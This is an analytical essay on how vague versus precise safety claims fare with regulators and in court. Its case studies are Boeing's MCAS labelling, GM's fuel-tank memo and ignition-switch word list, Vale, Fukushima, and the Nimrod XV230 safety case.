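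She also objected that British companies calculated the risks of their own facilities, whereas American agencies generally did their own analysis and applied it to a whole industry. British standards are also partly negotiated. Steinzor notes in a footnote that HSE compares a company's precautions with "good practice", which it defines by consensus with employers, trade associations, unions, suppliers and others. Such a group could agree on a specific figure, such as ten seconds for a valve, but if it couldn't, it might still agree on vaguer wording.

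Her criticism of the tolerated risk concerned two published numbers. One was an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for an individual worker. The guidance she quotes describes this as the maximum tolerable risk, and companies must still reduce the risk further where practicable. The other was a value of £1 million per life, then about $1.58 million, which she contrasted with the $8.8 million that the EPA had used. But she also reports that HSE generally considered six times the value of a life worth paying to avert a death, which is about $9.5 million and so more than the EPA's figure. She could criticize these numbers only because HSE had published them, which illustrates the risk a regulator takes by endorsing a figure.

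Staffing was another obstacle. The American offshore regulator had about 55 inspectors for some 3,500 facilities, and a safety case for a medium-sized North Sea platform ran from 390 to 610 pages. Steinzor doubted that Congress would pay for enough reviewers. She preferred mandatory fail-safe technology, public compliance documents, and strong civil and criminal liability.

Supporters of safety cases pointed out that the British North Sea had not had another major catastrophe since Piper Alpha. Steinzor replied that the HSE audit had found the physical plant in poor condition at more than half of the installations. Supporters also argued that safety cases made companies more accountable. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010), John Crum, an Apache oil executive who had worked on projects in British waters, said an operator had no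 excuse when things went wrong "because you're the one who wrote the plan". But this depends on how specific the plan is. A company that promised to close a valve "promptly", rather than within ten seconds, still has an excuse if it takes fourteen.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self Regulation* criticized the commission's recommendation and called for better-funded regulators. Steinzor was the organization's president, so its view was not independent of Steinzor's. The United States later adopted a system of required safety management programmes that, according to Weaver's *The Role of the Regulator* (2014), was meant to mimic many safety-case principles.

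### Boeing's "addition to Speed Trim"

Most of the regulators' motives discussed so far are inferences. For one company, a record shows employees choosing a description to make approval easier.

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. Faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

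Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. On 4 May 2013, its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, listed an autopilot change that resulted from MCAS among the risks to that goal. An entry in a Boeing compliance database from 21 May reads, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost" through changed manuals and training. The entry included a proposal to look into dropping the name MCAS and covering the function under "revised speed trim". Speed Trim was an existing system that also moved the stabilizer, but more slowly.

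In an email of 7 June, an employee summarized the group's reasoning that there might be "greater certification and training impact" if they emphasized that MCAS was a new function. The group decided to keep using the name inside Boeing but to describe MCAS externally as an addition to Speed Trim. They also agreed that a presentation to European regulators would describe it the same way. A Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, and was supposed to put the public's interests before the company's, approved the plan.

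Boeing told the FAA about MCAS, but its early briefings gave limited information, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing presented the software as a modification to Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, and FAA engineers did not examine it in detail. An international team of aviation authorities concluded that if FAA technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an "issue paper", a formal document on a particular design question. None of the 88 issue papers produced during certification dealt specifically with MCAS.

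In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. An FAA official who didn't know about the redesign agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it. Boeing also never told the FAA, airlines or pilots that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic".

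Boeing replied in a September 2020 letter to the committee that its employees had repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS, using its name and calling it a "new" system. It added that the 2013 team had recommended keeping the name. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, accepted that Boeing had not hidden MCAS from the FAA, that calling it part of Speed Trim was technically accurate, and that no senior officials had attended the 2013 meeting. They could not tell whether Boeing's later omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgement.

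The email is good evidence of motive because an employee wrote it for colleagues more than five years before the first crash. How much the label affected the FAA's review is less clear. The agency received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of its 91 certification plans to Boeing. A different label might not have overcome those weaknesses.

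The label also differs somewhat from a vague top-level claim. "MCAS is an addition to Speed Trim" was a true statement about how to classify one function. The conclusion that the aircraft complied with safety rules was a separate claim, as were Boeing's later statements to investors. But wording affects scrutiny in both cases. Calling MCAS a new function could have triggered further review, just as a ten-second limit prompts a reviewer to ask for test records. Boeing's employees considered that effect when they chose their words, but their emails don't show that anyone, at Boeing or elsewhere, chose "acceptably safe" for the same reason.

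### When loose rules make companies do more

A regulator's vague rules can also work against a company. In *Risk-based regulation is vague regulation*, a blog post on medical research, learninghealthadam argues that loose rules lead institutions to do more than regulators want. For drugs in the earliest human trials, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks researchers to consider the risks carefully but doesn't require full industrial manufacturing standards. Many institutions apply the full standards anyway. A venture capital firm estimated that this often adds more than $10 million in costs and up to a year of delay.

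The post gives two similar examples. In 2013 the FDA began encouraging drug companies to concentrate on high-risk trial data instead of checking every item, but few have done so. Universities send low-risk studies to ethics boards even when the rules exempt them. According to the blogger, compliance staff adopt the most cautious reading of the rules because nobody can tell what will satisfy the regulator.

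These examples come from an opinion piece, and vagueness may not be the only cause of over-compliance. The blogger concedes that full manufacturing standards can make sense for a company that plans to sell the drug, and a reader suggested that costly lawsuits and harsh penalties were to blame. Still, the examples give reason to doubt that loose wording always lets companies do less. The outcome probably depends on who has to settle the uncertainty. A cautious company will do too much if the regulator can refuse permission without specifying a standard, but it can do less if the regulator has to justify a refusal. Over-compliance also doesn't make a company's own claims more precise, since the company could submit 600 pages of evidence and still claim only that its product is "acceptably safe".

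Replacing loose rules with exact ones would have costs as well. The National Academies compare four types of rule:

| What the rule requires | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific action | Install a particular type of valve | Inspectors can easily check it | Companies have little freedom to use something better |
| A specific result | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit | Companies can choose the method | Measurement may be costly or unreliable |
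| Management of the whole risk, as in a safety case | Analyse the risks and carry out a safety plan | It works where outcomes are hard to measure | The agency may lack the expertise to review the plan |
| Avoidance of the harm itself | Prevent releases of hazardous substances | It addresses the harm directly | Penalties after an accident may be too weak a deterrent |

Flexible safety-case rules are especially useful for a novel system, which may have no established design for a regulator to prescribe and no accident record to use in setting an acceptable rate. A regulator who demanded a figure too early might get an invented one. But a regulator can let a company choose its own design and still require it to define the standard that design must meet. The oil company could install any valve it liked and propose its own closing time, and the regulator could still require it to write that time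 down.

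## When does the law make a precise safety claim costly?

A lawyer suing a company can obtain a safety case written for a regulator years earlier and read it to a jury. American courts make each side in a civil case hand over relevant documents, including internal emails and risk studies. Suppose an aircraft maker had written that it expected up to one fuel fire per million flying hours. After a fatal fire, the lawyer could tell the jury that the company had foreseen the deaths and accepted them. That argument would be much harder to make if the company had written only that the aircraft was "acceptably safe."

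### A price on each life

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause. In a negligence case, a manufacturer is broadly at fault if it left out a precaution that cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. This means B < p × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, p is the probability of the loss, and L is the size of the loss. A careful company would estimate all three, but its estimate can look callous once somebody has died.

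*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes one such estimate. In 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer, estimated for General Motors (GM) the value of preventing fires from leaking fuel. He valued each death at $200,000 and arrived at about $2.20 per new car, although he added that a human fatality was "really beyond value". In 1999 six people burned in a GM car sued the company in Los Angeles. Their lawyers used Ivey's memo against GM and argued that it could have moved the fuel tank to a safer position for $8.59 per car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. One juror said, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." A judge later cut the total to about $1.2 billion.

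GM's figure was also too low. A typical estimate among economists around the time of the trial was $7 million per life. Viscusi calculates that, at that value, preventing the fires was worth about $77 per car, nine times the cost of moving the tank. Writing the number down hurt GM in court, but it also exposed a poor decision that a vaguer memo would have hidden.

*Corporate risk analysis*, a 2000 paper by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, reports an experiment that bears on whether a better analysis would have protected the company. The 489 participants, all eligible for jury service, read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a safer electrical design, or $4 million per life and $400 per vehicle. The carmaker kept the old design, people died, and the courts awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants received standard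 legal instructions and then decided whether to add punitive damages and, if so, how much.

Each group read a different account of the company's decision. In one version, the company had done no cost-benefit analysis. In another, it had valued each life at $800,000, so the benefit of saving ten lives was $8 million, far less than the cost of the change. In a third, it had valued each life at $3 million, the figure the US car-safety regulator then applied to its own rules. This raised the benefit to $30 million, still less than the cost. Viscusi (2002) added two more versions in a follow-up study with 206 people.

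| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 per life | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at the regulator's $3 million per life | No lower | $10 million |
| Sequel: an engineer's analysis played no part in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
| Sequel: the company explained that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

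When the company placed a higher value on life, participants responded with a larger award. Viscusi suggests that they treated the company's figure as a minimum they had to exceed to make the company take safety more seriously.

The company that did no analysis still "thought there might be some risk" but did not believe the risk would be significant, a view about as vague as "acceptably safe". It faced a smaller median award than the companies that had put a price on a life, but 85 per cent of participants still wanted to punish it.

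The experiment tested reactions to a price on human life, which a precise safety claim doesn't need to include. A limit of one fire per million flying hours, for example, puts no dollar value on a life. Jurors might therefore resent it less, but they might also treat it as proof that the company knew about the danger. Viscusi reports that in an earlier case over GM fuel tanks, jurors who had heard the company's risk analysis kept telling an interviewer that "they knew".

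In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepted Viscusi's results for the sake of argument but questioned his explanation, hindsight bias, which is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. But all the participants knew about the deaths, and only the company's reasoning varied between groups. MacCoun thought participants might object to weighing lives against money, which would be a disagreement about values rather than a mistake. He also warned that such experiments can show that a bias exists but can't measure its size in real trials, where jurors deliberate together.

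Exxon paid Viscusi to study punitive damages in 1998, according to Multinational Monitor (1999), a campaigning magazine, while the company was appealing against a $5 billion punitive award for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The magazine's report predates the mock-jury study and doesn't link the money to it.

### The words GM told its engineers to avoid

A company that fears how a jury will read its documents can try to control what its employees write. GM did this in training slides that became public because of a faulty ignition switch. The key in some of its small cars could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and could disable the airbags. GM took more than a decade to recall the cars, and investigators and claims administrators linked the fault to more than 100 deaths.

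The slides are attached to the *Consent Order* (2014) between GM and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car-safety regulator. On 31 January 2008, GM had shown them to engineers who worked on car interiors. One slide listed about 70 words and phrases to avoid in reports and presentations. Some were lurid, such as "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also included "defect", "dangerous", "problem", "serious" and "safety".

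The next slide suggested replacements. Instead of writing that a part had failed, an engineer might write that it "broke & separated 10mm". "Bad" became "below specification". These changes made the reports more precise, and the slides also told engineers to avoid ambiguity and vague generalizations. But "problem" became "issue, condition, matter", "safety" became "has potential safety implications", and "defect" became "does not perform to design". An engineer who followed this advice would describe a broken part exactly without saying whether it made the car unsafe. A safety case written this way would have precise evidence under a vague top-level claim.

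The words "defect" and "safety" also had legal consequences. Under US law, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it relates to safety has five working days to notify NHTSA, and must also notify the vehicles' owners. Someone who reports that a switch "does not perform to design" leaves somebody else to decide whether these duties apply.

The slides give some direct evidence of GM's motives. In them, GM told engineers to imagine their words in a newspaper and to consider how outsiders would interpret a document. As a warning, it described a trial in which lawyers had produced a 1999 memo by a DaimlerChrysler manager, who wrote that a proposed survey might lend "product liability credence" to a theory the company had "long ignored". GM evidently wanted to keep similar sentences out of its own files. It may also have wanted to stop engineers from exaggerating,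 since calling a car a deathtrap doesn't help anyone repair it. The slides don't mention escaping the duty to notify NHTSA as a reason to avoid the word "defect".

The training also came too late to explain GM's first mistakes with the ignition switch, because engineers were already treating the loss of power as a matter of customer convenience in 2005. That December, GM sent dealers and NHTSA a service bulletin about the switch. A draft had said that the cars could "stall", but the final version did not, according to CNN's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). GM staff regarded "stall" as a "hot" word because it suggested that the car needed a recall, but they did not always avoid it. A February 2005 notice, sent to dealers but not to car owners, had used the word, according to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), the inquiry that GM commissioned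 from a former federal prosecutor.

Valukas concluded that the training on language contributed to GM's lack of urgency, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. Business Standard reported that some employees also told him they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. Whether or not a lawyer had ever told them this, their belief shows how the fear of lawsuits affected them. Viscusi argues that GM stopped discussing safety frankly because of verdicts such as the one over Ivey's memo, but he concedes that nobody has established the causal link.

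In the consent order, GM admitted that it had failed to notify NHTSA in time and agreed to pay $35 million, the maximum penalty for a related series of violations. It also promised new training that would disavow the kind of advice that had weakened the safety message.

### Why investors can rarely sue over general praise

A company's public statements carry a different legal risk from its internal files, because investors can sue if a statement misled them. In the United States, they generally have to show that the statement was false or misleading and that a reasonable investor would have considered it important. Investors usually can't show either about general praise, which courts call puffery because it is too general for a reasonable person to rely on.

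In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a suit against the health insurer Cigna. Cigna had told investors that it had policies for complying with the law and took compliance seriously. A government agency then penalized it for serious breaches of the rules on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The court held that Cigna's statements were too generic for investors to treat as assurances that it was complying.

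The same reasoning favours vague safety claims. An investor would struggle to prove that "we are committed to safety" was false when the company said it. But if the company says "we tested every fuel coupling this year", its maintenance records could show that it missed some. A lawyer checking a draft annual report therefore has a reason to prefer the first sentence, even if the engineers can support the second.

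Vale, a Brazilian mining company, made both kinds of statement. In January 2019, one of its mining-waste dams, near the town of Brumadinho, collapsed and killed 270 people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Vale in April 2022, alleging that the company had told investors that it followed the strictest international practices and that auditors had certified all of its dams as stable. The claim about strict practices comes close to puffery on its own, but the claim about certification is specific because it depends on a formal stability declaration for each dam.

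According to the SEC, Vale had obtained some of these declarations by manipulating the audits and knew that the Brumadinho dam did not meet international standards. If so, the statement about certification was misleading even though the certificates existed. Vale settled the case for $55.9 million in March 2023, so no court decided which statements broke the law. The case still fits the usual rule fairly well, because the declarations were definite enough for the SEC to investigate.

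### Boeing's sweeping assurance

The rule explains less well why Boeing paid a penalty. On 27 November 2018, a month after the first crash of a 737 MAX, the company called the aircraft "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" in a press release. The claim sounds like puffery because it gives no accident rate and no way to compare one aircraft with another.

But Boeing's Safety Review Board had examined the risk that MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the crash, would activate repeatedly when it shouldn't. The board considered the extra work for the crew and how little time they might have to respond, according to Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022). The board concluded that the software posed an "airplane safety issue" that Boeing had to fix, and senior managers learned of this around 15 November. Six days later, Boeing's communications team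 suggested removing mention of the planned MCAS redesign from the draft press release, according to ISS's *December 31st deadline approaching in $201 million Boeing SEC Fair Fund*, which draws on the SEC's order. The published version mentioned neither the safety issue nor the redesign, but highlighted parts of an Indonesian government report that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance.

The SEC (2022) found that Boeing and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had negligently misled investors. It also objected to statements Muilenburg made in April 2019, after the second crash. He had said that nothing had slipped through the aircraft's certification, although he knew of information that called parts of the process into question. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

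The press release was misleading mainly because of what it left out. Readers who saw a general assurance alongside a list of other people's possible mistakes would reasonably assume that Boeing had found nothing seriously wrong with the aircraft. After a fatal crash, people wanted to know whether the aircraft was safe to fly, so they were more likely to rely on an assurance they might have dismissed as advertising a year earlier. Keeping the more specific draft would have been legally safer for Boeing.

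The settlement doesn't establish that a court would have reached the same conclusion. Unlike private investors, the SEC also didn't need to prove that anyone had relied on the statement or lost money. The SEC found negligence, which is little help in explaining why Boeing chose those words.

### Fukushima and the fear of admitting risk

Regulators can share a company's legal worries if they have approved its plants and must defend those approvals. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament reported on the causes in July 2012 and examined why Japan had done so little to prepare for severe accidents, which damage the reactor core and go beyond what the plant was designed for.

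The commission found that the plant's operator, TEPCO, had resisted new safety rules, partly because it thought they would weaken its position in potential lawsuits. For decades residents had sued to stop reactors, while operators and the government had argued that the plants were already safe. A new requirement would have given residents grounds to question whether the plants had been safe without it. TEPCO also worried that the rules would interfere with its operations, and it worked through the electricity industry's federation to delay them. The regulators had publicly committed to the view that nuclear plants were safe, so they were reluctant to press for changes.

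This is stronger evidence of motive than an outsider's inference, because the commission had legal powers to obtain documents and questioned the people involved. In October 2012 TEPCO acknowledged that it had feared the political, economic and legal consequences of admitting that its plants needed improvement.

Here, though, the fear of lawsuits led operators and regulators to issue a denial rather than a vague claim. They denied that a severe accident was a realistic possibility, which a single accident could disprove. A modest but honest claim, such as "we estimate a small chance of core damage and are working to reduce it", was a greater legal risk because residents could have used it in court immediately, while the denial was safe as long as no accident happened.

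### Where vague wording gives no cover

Several parts of the law also push companies to be more precise. A manufacturer that knows about a hidden danger usually has to warn the people who use its product, and a court can find a warning inadequate if it is too vague to act on. GM's February 2005 notice usefully advised removing unnecessary items from key chains, but GM gave this advice to dealers and relied on them to pass it on to drivers.

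A company can't always avoid liability by not assessing its risks, either. Negligence generally depends on what a company knew or should have known, so failing to assess an obvious risk can itself be negligent. Most of Viscusi's participants likewise chose to punish the company that had done no analysis.

Lawsuits can also uncover what a company has failed to investigate. GM's staff had puzzled for years over why the fault affected older cars but not newer ones. By 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer had taken two switches apart and found that the part had changed, according to testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee. Careful wording in GM's reports could not have prevented that discovery. In 2015 the company agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle a criminal case over concealing the defect from NHTSA and the public.

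The law of misrepresentation covers half-truths as well as outright lies. A company that speaks about a risk may have to include facts that would change how a reader understood the statement, as in Boeing's case. Some newer laws apply this principle directly to safety claims. California's SB 53, for example, forbids AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

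Precision can even help a defendant. A Texas jury awarded punitive damages against Ford over a seat-belt part, after an expert testified that the company weighed the cost of repairs against the cost of deaths and lawsuits. An appeals court overturned the award because the part was consistent with ones that NHTSA had found acceptable. Ford could point to a definite standard that someone else had examined, whereas a company whose documents called its seat belts only "adequate" would have had to persuade the court that they were adequate.

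Vague wording protects a company best when its opponent has to prove that a particular sentence was false, as investors who sue usually do. It protects much less when the case depends on what the company knew, what it should have found out, or whether it warned people. Suppose an aircraft maker's tests show fuel seeping close to a hot surface, but its safety case says only that the aircraft is "acceptably safe". Nobody could easily sue over that phrase before an accident. If the fuel then caught fire, the test results would matter more than the wording, and a jury might see the vague conclusion as an attempt to hide them.

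A company has to choose its words before it knows what kind of case it will face, if any. Its lawyers can easily imagine a jury seeing a damaging figure. They may find it harder to foresee the harm that could follow if an engineer softens a warning and a manager then fails to act on it. The company could therefore write vaguely even where doing so would help it little in court.

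## What happens when a safety case is written after the decision?

A company that fears a regulator or a jury is usually still waiting for a decision, but other safety cases cover equipment that has been in service for years and that its owners intend to keep using. In a passage of his Piper Alpha report that the Military Aviation Authority quotes, Lord Cullen described a safety case as the way an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". An operator that is already convinced may see the demonstration as a formality. This happened with the RAF's Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft whose safety case was signed off with much of the work not done.

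### A fire in an aircraft that worked

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in the air during a routine mission over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. They sent a mayday and turned for Kandahar, but six minutes after the first fire warning a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died.

The government appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the wider causes, and he reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he said that the crew never had a chance of controlling the fire because it started in a part of the fuselage they could not reach, which had no automatic fire suppression.

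Fuel had touched a duct carrying air at about 400°C. In the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave traces the danger to three design changes. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969. Its successor connected an extra air-conditioning pack to the duct in about 1979 and permanently fitted air-to-air refuelling equipment to the aircraft in about 1989. He thought the fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling, with a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely source.

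If the fuel did overflow, nothing on the aircraft had broken. As the Military Aviation Authority points out, the valve released fuel as its designers intended, the duct was meant to be hot, and the crew and maintainers had done their jobs correctly. An inspector looking for worn parts would not have found this danger, but a safety case should have identified it, because the people who write one are supposed to ask how parts in good condition might interact.

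### "Safe anyway"

The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from Haddon-Cave's Review in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of deviance*. By then the aircraft had been flying for about 30 years. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed it was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as paperwork to record what everybody already knew.

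Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A fleet that flew 20,000 hours a year, like the invented one in the fuel-fire example, would log 600,000 hours. Even with no fires, that record would rule out only fire rates above about five per million flying hours, at 95 per cent confidence. The Nimrod's record also covered an aircraft that changed over time. It had no extra air-conditioning pack for its first decade and no permanent refuelling equipment for its first two. The RAF then used it much more heavily from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

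The fleet had also lost three aircraft in those years: one to bird strikes, one to a stall, and one that its crew ditched because of a fire they could not put out. People could still say that the Nimrod had "successfully flown for 30 years", because "successfully" is about as vague as "acceptably safe". In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. It was the same kind of duct that later ignited the fuel. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

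The Ministry of Defence's *Tornado Safety Case* (2004) is an example of a safety case written for an aircraft already in service. Its top-level claim was that the ministry's operations of the Tornado, a combat jet, were "acceptably safe". Some of the supporting claims were in the past tense because they referred to design and production that had already finished. This does not show that the Tornado was unsafe, but an author who has to support a past-tense claim will tend to search the archives for proof that the old work was sound. Haddon-Cave called this habit "archaeology" and criticized it in safety cases for older military equipment generally.

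### Open hazards beneath a settled conclusion

BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built and modified the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot duct, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, BAE had recommended only further work.

A claim that an aircraft is safe depends on every serious hazard being under control. In the calculus that Herd and colleagues use, a claim with no findings for or against it gets a belief of zero and an uncertainty of one. A reader can't be more confident that all the hazards are under control than that any particular one is. With H73 unassessed, the conclusion should therefore have been that nobody yet knew whether the aircraft was safe, however good the work on the other hazards was. The vague word "safe"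 made this easier to miss, because nobody had to say which hazards it covered.

The safety case also contained specific statements about the part of the aircraft where the fire began. Several were false, as the Military Aviation Authority explains:

| Statement in the safety case | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and suppress a fire there | There was no such system |
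| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply the extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and, on operational aircraft, once a fortnight by 2006 |

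If one leak per million hours is the rate for a whole aircraft, the fleet would have to fly 30 million hours a year to have 30 leaks. That would require more than 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night.

These statements are precise, and precise claims are easier to refute than vague ones, but only if they reach somebody who knows the facts. A mechanic could have disproved the first statement by looking for the fire extinguisher. But in another speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had helped to write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

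The false statement about fire suppression may also have made reviewers less likely to notice the others, because anyone who believed that the aircraft could put out a fire by itself had less reason to ask how one might start.

### The handover

The ministry's Nimrod project team was BAE's customer and responsible for the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave both the impression that it had completed its task properly and that they could sign off the work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately hidden from the project team how much of the hazard work was unfinished. In his 2017 speech, he recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

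In such a meeting, "complete" can mean that a contractor has delivered the reports it promised or that it has dealt with the hazards. A listener who expects good news will probably assume the second. The customer could have found out which was meant by asking how many hazards were still open.

The project team could also have counted them, because it had BAE's reports. But it had delegated the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision, and it did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, who asked no intelligent questions, and it later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry had relied on BAE because BAE had built the aircraft, and QinetiQ had signed without checking independently, so the three organizations' names on the safety case did not represent three layers of checking.

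The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself. It classified H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave said it plainly was not. This closed the gap in the safety case without moving the duct or the fuel.

The team's leader, George Baber, told the 2008 inquest that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe to fly if the team had known then what it had since learned, according to a BBC report copied into the pilots' forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. An RAF officer told the same hearing that the hazard assessment could have identified the risk but that someone had made a mistake.

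### From "tolerable" to "safe to operate"

In British defence, "tolerable" was a technical term for a middle band of risk, between "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable". According to Ministry of Defence guidance, the ministry's safety standard required a project to determine whether a risk was "broadly acceptable, or tolerable and ALARP". A risk in the middle band therefore met the requirement only once somebody had shown that it was also as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Ministry of Defence (2013) later repeated a warning from its safety policy that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable", because a tolerable risk needs continuing review and further reduction where possible.

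The phrase "tolerably safe" blurs this distinction by making half of the requirement sound like the whole. Its documented use in the Nimrod affair came after the crash, in QinetiQ's October 2007 report on the fuel system. In *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* (2008), a thread on the same pilots' forum, an anonymous contributor with experience of military safety assessments wrote that several aircraft project teams liked to call their aircraft "tolerably safe", meaning that the risk was tolerable but not necessarily ALARP, "as though this was some sort of important achievement".

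Another contributor alleged that someone had inserted the phrase after QinetiQ circulated a draft, and that the ministry said all copies of it had been destroyed. The first contributor found it "all too believable" that the ministry had asked for the change, but added that QinetiQ often sent out drafts for comment. Nobody has produced the draft, so the allegation remains unproven.

The September 2002 issue of the ministry's Business Procedure 1201 reportedly defined "tolerably safe" as "targets achieved and ALARP demonstrated", but the phrase had gone from the procedure by September 2005. By 2007, a reader who remembered the old definition would have taken "tolerably safe" to mean that the risk was ALARP, while some project teams used it for risks that might not be. Haddon-Cave rejected the teams' usage and insisted that a risk was either tolerable and ALARP or intolerable. His position is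 open to dispute, because other ministry definitions allow a risk to fall in the tolerable band before anyone has shown that it is ALARP.

QinetiQ's report made 30 recommendations for the ministry to consider and act on "where appropriate" before treating the risks as ALARP. But the first recommendation described the existing flying restrictions and extra maintenance as enough to reduce the risks to "acceptable levels". The forum contributor couldn't tell which way of operating the aircraft each statement referred to. On 4 December 2007 the defence secretary, Des Browne, told Parliament that QinetiQ had confirmed the fuel system was "safe to operate" in light of the measures taken since the crash. He left out the outstanding recommendations, so a listener couldn't have known that the report contained more than one conclusion.

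The coroner, Andrew Walker, reached a much harsher verdict in May 2008. He found that the Nimrod had never been airworthy and called for the fleet to be grounded until it met the ALARP standard, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures*. The Ministry of Defence replied that it would not ask its personnel to fly in aircraft it did not believe were safe. The ministry was offering its decision to fly as evidence that the aircraft was safe, but it was supposed to justify that decision with evidence of safety.

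Haddon-Cave thought the coroner had misunderstood ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). They disagreed partly about timing. A repair can be reasonably practicable and still take months, and ALARP does not by itself determine whether aircraft may fly in the meantime.

### Did the Review blame the right people?

Haddon-Cave named ten people: three at BAE, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ, and two former heads of military logistics. BAE apologised unreservedly and accepted "full responsibility" for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*). In that statement, BAE did not concede that it had deliberately kept information from its customer. The company also said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource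 Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). Three weeks later, Campaign Against Arms Trade published *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009).

BAE's objection about the cause had some merit, because investigators could establish only what had probably happened. Enemy forces had cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage then disappeared. But the criticism of BAE's safety work doesn't depend on where the fuel came from, because the hazards would still have been open if XV230 had landed safely.

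The two logistics chiefs are on the list because Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganization. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes how a 1998 airworthiness report warned of the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod fleet. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The logistics organization then had to cut its costs by a fifth in about five years. A former senior RAF officer told the Review that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. Baber felt "abandoned" after a reorganization removed a level of senior airworthiness oversight above him. Haddon-Cave concluded that these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and a colleague but did not excuse them.

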